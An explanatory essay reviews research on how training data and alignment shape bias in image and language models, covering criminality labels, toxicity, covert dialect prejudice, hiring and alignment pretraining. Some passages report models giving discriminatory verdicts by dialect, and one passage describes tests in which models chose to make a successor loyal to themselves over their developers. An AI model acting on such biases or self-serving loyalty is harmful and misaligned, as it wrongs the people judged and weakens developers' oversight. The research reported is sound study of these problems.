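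Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, repeated the comparison with other photographs and other labels. The large LAION models gave crime labels to only 3% of faces in one set of photographs and 7–8% in another, which confirms that the earlier percentages depended heavily on the choice of labels. They measured the relative gap between groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the gap is 0.5, because the first rate is 50% higher. With the larger dataset, the large model's average gap between racial groups grew from 2.8 to 4.0 on the first set and from 2.2 to 4.6 on the second. The small model's gap shrank on one set and grew on the other, although they describe the increase as uniform in the paper's text. Such ratios are unstable when a label is rare, since rates of 1% and 3% give a gap of 2. Even so, this independent test supports Birhane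 and her co-authors' finding about the large model.

It also suggests that private data is not necessarily cleaner. OpenAI's large model gave crime labels to 13% of the faces in the first set, more than four times the share for the LAION models. LAION's datasets have attracted most of the criticism partly because critics can examine them.

Labels that compare people to animals were much rarer. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled two Black friends as gorillas, but the models in the 2024 paper gave such labels scores close to zero. *DataComp* (2023) tested models trained on images with blurred faces, using race and gender labels as the neutral options. Those models classified at most 0.1% of any group as non-human.

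One explanation for why more data might make a large model worse is that a model that imitates people better also picks up their subtler prejudices. People readily judge character from the face alone, with little justification. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger a CLIP model's training dataset, the more the structure of its facial impressions resembled that of human ones. Birhane and her co-authors noticed something similar in a preliminary check, where the "criminal" scores of some faces changed with the width of the face and the prominence of the cheekbones, the kind of features by which nineteenth-century physiognomists claimed to recognise criminals.

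### How far the captions explain a model's bias

None of these tests traces a model's associations to particular captions. Girrbach and colleagues could try this with their labels for the people in LAION-400M, which cover the roughly 200 million figures large enough for the software to judge.

One audit compared the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with those in the dataset as a whole. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times as high. The share perceived as Black was 51% higher and the share of men 57% higher, while the shares perceived as White and East Asian were both 22% lower. The person pictured might be a victim, a lawyer or an actor rather than a criminal, but CLIP still learns the association because it is trained only to match whole images with whole captions.

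The race labels are rough. Two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier, and they often differed over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The researchers trained the classifier on images whose captions mentioned related countries or terms, so it may have learned to recognise clothing and settings as well as faces. If it tends to label people in war photographs as Middle Eastern, part of the 206% comes from labelling errors.

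For gender, the researchers also compared the dataset with the models. They calculated how often captions containing each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They then measured whether CLIP matched each word more closely with images of women or of men. A linear fit between the two measures accounted for 57–71% of the variation between words, depending on the test images. They also had Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures, draw each role 100 times, and there a linear fit accounted for about 64%.

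This is the best evidence in these audits that models absorb the imbalances in their data. The 60–70% figure measures how well the dataset predicts which words lean towards men or women, and by how much relative to one another. It is not the share of a model's bias that the data causes, because the fit could be perfect even if a model doubled every imbalance in its data. The researchers also did not retrain a model on altered data, which would have tested cause and effect directly. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the data indirectly, for example when a word often appears alongside another word that is itself linked to men.

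For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the role words appeared with people who were not White. This leaves a gap in the critics' argument where the face test results are most alarming. One small model trained on LAION-400M labelled 66% of Black faces, 52% of Latino faces, 37% of White faces and 24% of Asian faces as criminals. Of these four groups, crime captions in the same dataset overrepresent Black people most, then Latino people, and underrepresent White and East Asian people. The two patterns are consistent, but four groups are too few to prove a connection. The largest imbalance in the captions is for people perceived as Middle Eastern, whom the face test did not measure because the Chicago database has no such category.

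### Hate speech in web text

All this evidence comes from captions and image models, and it does not automatically apply to language models. An article that reports a racist remark can also condemn it, but a caption of a few words has little room for the moral judgements that the optimists expect a model to learn from.

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, looked for hate speech in the text of Common Crawl itself. They took a random 1% of the files from a late 2020 snapshot and filtered the pages by language, which left 5.8 million. A classifier based on BERT flagged 5.24% of these pages, and an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02%. A third method, which searched for a list of hateful words and phrases, flagged 6.38% of pages when it required at least three matches and 17.78% when it required only one.

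These rates are more than ten times the Hate Content Rate of LAION's captions, but the comparison is misleading because a page has many more chances to trigger a match than a caption. If one sentence in a thousand triggers a classifier, a page of 50 sentences has about a 5% chance of being flagged. The three methods also flagged different content. The word list found racial slurs, the older classifier also found debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories about race, and many of the pages flagged by the BERT classifier were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. The classifiers did not distinguish pages that promote hatred from pages that argue against it, so the flagged debates may include rebuttals that the optimists hope a model will learn from.

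Luccioni and Viviano also applied a common filter to these raw pages, keeping those that a model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia could easily predict. In the best-scoring third of pages, the share with three or more sexual terms dropped from 1.36% to 0.42%. The share flagged as hate speech barely changed. The older classifier flagged 3.47% of these pages, slightly less than in the full sample, and the BERT classifier flagged 5.77%, slightly more. Hateful prose can also be fluent and well edited, and a filter that selects for good style will keep it.

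## What alignment training changes and what it leaves

The effect of pretraining data on a model's writing was easiest to see around 2020, when the best-known language models were still base models. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 100,000 sentences from the public replica of GPT-2's training data, cut them in half and had five models continue each first half 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the harmless openings. CTRL, a model that can imitate particular sources, did so for 44% even when imitating Wikipedia.

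These figures overstate the risk in ordinary use. A 50% chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts corresponds to about one toxic continuation in 37 if every opening is equally risky, and to a somewhat higher rate if some are riskier than others. The researchers also chose the sentences so that half were toxic. This means at least a third of the "harmless" openings must have come from sentences that became toxic later in the original text.

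Gehman and colleagues also looked for the source of the toxicity and found that about 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data scored as toxic. They counted 63,000 documents from banned or restricted Reddit forums, the figure that Bender and colleagues cite. These were pages that forum members had linked to, such as news articles, rather than their own posts, and they made up less than 1% of the dataset. Unlike the LAION audits, the research also included a direct test of cause and effect. When the researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic pages, the share of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Continuing it on toxic pages raised the share to 77%. Blocking a list of offensive words lowered it only from 48% to 43%.

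### How little text it takes

The optimists' main reply is that later training can select the good from what a base model has learned. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) provided early evidence for this at OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They wrote down how GPT-3 should handle eight sensitive topics. On human characteristics, for instance, it should treat attractiveness as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. A professional writer then answered 80 questions based on these positions, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on the answers. Only ten of the questions targeted GPT-3's weaknesses, and the rest covered subjects like history, science and housing policy.

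The retrained models produced less toxic text, and human raters who did not know which model had written each answer judged that the retrained models' answers matched the stated positions better. The largest model improved most, and its scores on most standard tests stayed within about 1% of the original's. The words that base models used most distinctively for Black people included "monster" and "thug", while the retrained models used more neutral ones such as "All American". Models trained instead on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia showed a smaller drop in toxicity and still used derogatory words.

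The 80 answers contained at most 27,200 words in total, far too few to teach a model from scratch how to discuss beauty, religion and race. The training must have drawn on something GPT-3 had already learned, as the optimists say. But the raters judged how well the model followed positions that two researchers had written on topics they had chosen. The training also left some stereotypes in place and added others. Smaller retrained models still linked Muslims with terrorism, and the largest newly tended to describe them as heterosexual.

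Developers now use far more examples and human ratings, and models express much less overt bias when asked about a group. In one test, where the questions didn't include enough information to answer them, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that language models often pass such tests easily.

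### Judging people by their dialect

A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still apply it, which is called covert bias. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for this without mentioning race. They gave 12 models thousands of tweets in African American English and standard American English, some of them in pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, the first tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the second began "I am so happy". The researchers measured the probability each model gave to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the African American English tweet and 0.01 after the standard one, the model associates the word with African American English. They averaged the logarithm of the ratio between these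 two probabilities over all the tweets.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words like "passionate" and "intelligent". For writers of African American English, its top five adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted writers of the dialect in 68.7% of cases and writers of standard English in 62.1%. When sentencing convicted murderers, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for writers of the dialect and 22.8% for writers of standard English. Although no court would decide a case from a tweet, the gap shows that dialect alone can affect a model's decision.

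Ten of the 12 models had no training from human feedback, so these averages mostly describe models without it. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the researchers named the group. For writers of the dialect, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap between overt and covert bias therefore widened because overt bias shrank. The comparison is small, and the two models may have differed in other ways. It supports the claim that feedback training left covert bias largely intact, but not that it made covert bias worse.

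Hofmann and colleagues also claim that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. But they compared models' reactions to individual tweets with people's descriptions of a group in surveys, so a fairer test would have people judge the same tweets. The main result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers also tried other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with errors, and concluded that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not adequately explain it.

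They think developers corrected the racism they knew about. Data filters and human raters can catch a slur or an insulting generalisation, but few people notice when a reader trusts a writer less because of a verb form.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI rate tweets on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, the standard English version scored better than the dialect version on nearly every trait, though most differences were small or moderate. Showing both versions together widened most of the gaps, and the average effect for DeepSeek's model grew by about half. This matters for hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants against each other. But the largest gaps were in ratings of how articulate, coherent and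 sophisticated a tweet was, so some of the difference may reflect a judgement of formal style rather than of the person.

Telling the DeepSeek and OpenAI models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse in these comparisons, so training had not removed overt bias either. The researchers then trained Meta's model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, which narrowed the gap on about half of the traits and widened it on others.

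In a study of housing, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured the probability the models assigned to adjectives that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than standard American English for tenants but did less well as the relationship became more personal. This suggests the models respond to a dialect's status as well as to race. An AI model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

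### Hidden associations and written reasoning

Models also show covert bias when the prompt contains no dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test that measures how readily people connect a group with good or bad words. They gave eight aligned models lists of words and asked them to attach one of two groups or names to each word. The score adds the shares of stereotyped answers in the two halves of a list and subtracts 1, so 1 means complete stereotyping and 0 means an even split. In one case, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

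The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in a word-association test, and on 19 in a second test that involved decisions, where the bias was weaker. In the decision test, for example, GPT-4 tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and her husband Ben one on management. Words such as "black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to race, which may inflate some scores.

Larger models tended to score higher on the word test. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reported a similar result on a medical version of the test, where DeepSeek's chat model scored 0.47 and a very small Qwen model scored 0.22. Capable models may learn stereotypes more thoroughly. But a model too weak to follow the task would answer almost at random and score near zero, so the trend could partly reflect skill at following instructions.

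Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with and without this step, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the earlier study.

| Models tested | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
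| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For Claude, the same model's score fell by more than two-thirds, but the drop for OpenAI's models may have other causes, since o3 and GPT-4.1 are different models. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that people tend to use in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no similar reduction, so reasoning did not simply weaken all associations. The most likely explanation is that some models recognise a social stereotype and apply a norm against it when they reason. This is good evidence for the optimists, but the same norm had little effect on Gemini and Llama, and a company that turns reasoning off to save money may bring the bias back.

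### Hiring

Newer models appear to do more than repeat human prejudice when judging job applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models that were told applicants' race, and only GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured White applicants over Black ones, by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. Women also did as well as men or better. Models may still be biased against women on pay, since *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they preferred female candidates but recommended lower salaries for them than for otherwise identical men.

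In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) traced such preferences to alignment training. They gave 29 models invented applicants for 177 occupations, with race, gender and disability stated outright. The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, but disabled applicants 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Human employers in earlier field experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

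In ten pairs of base and aligned models, alignment training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled applicants. The base models' decisions barely depended on applicants' qualifications, so their small biases are not evidence of fairness. Much of the increase may come from the aligned models using the information in an application at all.

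These results count against the simple prediction that a model will reproduce the biases in its pretraining data. They are compatible with the dialect studies, because a model that favours an applicant described as Black may still mark down a cover letter written in African American English. None of these studies compared the strength of the two effects for the same applicant.

### Changing the pretraining data

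If alignment training selects from what a model already contains, changing the pretraining data should change the outcome. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In two of the models, about 1% of the text was artificial documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly in difficult situations. The study then gave each model a choice between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

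The documents about good behaviour produced the drop from 45% to 9% mentioned earlier. The researchers had based these documents on the test questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents, which suggests the drop was not just memorisation. Documents about bad behaviour had a smaller effect, raising the rate on the matched questions to 51% and leaving the rate on the others at 40%. Removing most existing text about AI lowered the two rates to 31% and 22%, so adding good examples worked better than removing this text.

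All the models then received the same alignment training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one. This supports the critics, because later training did not erase the effect of the pretraining data. It also supports the optimists, because adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training achieved most of the benefit. But the models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting over days as an AI system.

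After alignment training, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI unexpectedly behaved better than the ordinary model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest why this can happen. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the total.

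The experiment was based on the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has room for, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, a concept's entanglement is the largest overlap between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy network, a rare pattern's entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. In the language models, training on 4chan text likewise made toxicity easier to detect from the network's internal activity. Detection improved by only about one percentage point on average, but by much more in some parts of the network.

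Li and colleagues then pushed the activity of 30 such parts away from toxicity while the model was writing. Without this correction, more 4chan text in the training data made the output more toxic. With a strong correction, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, though too much 4chan text reversed the benefit. This result supports Wentworth's idea that a model needs a clear concept before training can point to it, and it counts against filtering out all offensive text. It gives no reason to keep unidentified stereotypes, because developers can only push a model away from what they can detect. The correction also differs from ordinary alignment training, which, according to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, bypasses a model's capacity for toxic writing without removing it.

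### Whose values alignment training adds

Another objection applies even when alignment training works. Bender and colleagues had already pointed out that somebody must choose the text for later training, and that such choices are political. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) applies this concern to Solaiman and Dennison's method, arguing that the values and experiences of the engineers, the writers of the answers and the people who rate the results all matter. Solaiman and Dennison agreed, writing that their positions came from an American perspective, shaped by laws and industry priorities that powerful institutions had largely made, and that setting one position for a large group risks marginalising minorities within it. Raters also have biases they are unaware of, as *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* points out, so they may approve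 an answer for the same bad reasons that made it common on the web.

The treatment of disability shows how this can happen without ill will. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to align Olmo 3, an open model. The examples mentioned disability almost as often as race or gender, but those that argued for a group's equality were 40% rarer for disability than for race and 34% rarer than for gender. Inside the model, alignment training also shifted disability towards lower chances of being hired, and race and gender towards higher ones. The researchers did not retrain the model on balanced examples, so they have not proved that the shortage caused the shift against disability. But as in the dialect results, alignment training helped most with the prejudices that its designers had paid most attention to.

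The optimists can answer that somebody has to choose a model's values anyway, and that alignment data makes the choice easier to see and change. One person could read Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers in an afternoon, and another community could write 80 different ones. The choices made so far have also had some good results, since even the penalty for disabled applicants was much smaller than among human employers. This answer is persuasive only if outsiders can see the data and have some say over it. Among the model families Wang and colleagues tested, only Olmo 3's developers had published all of its training data.
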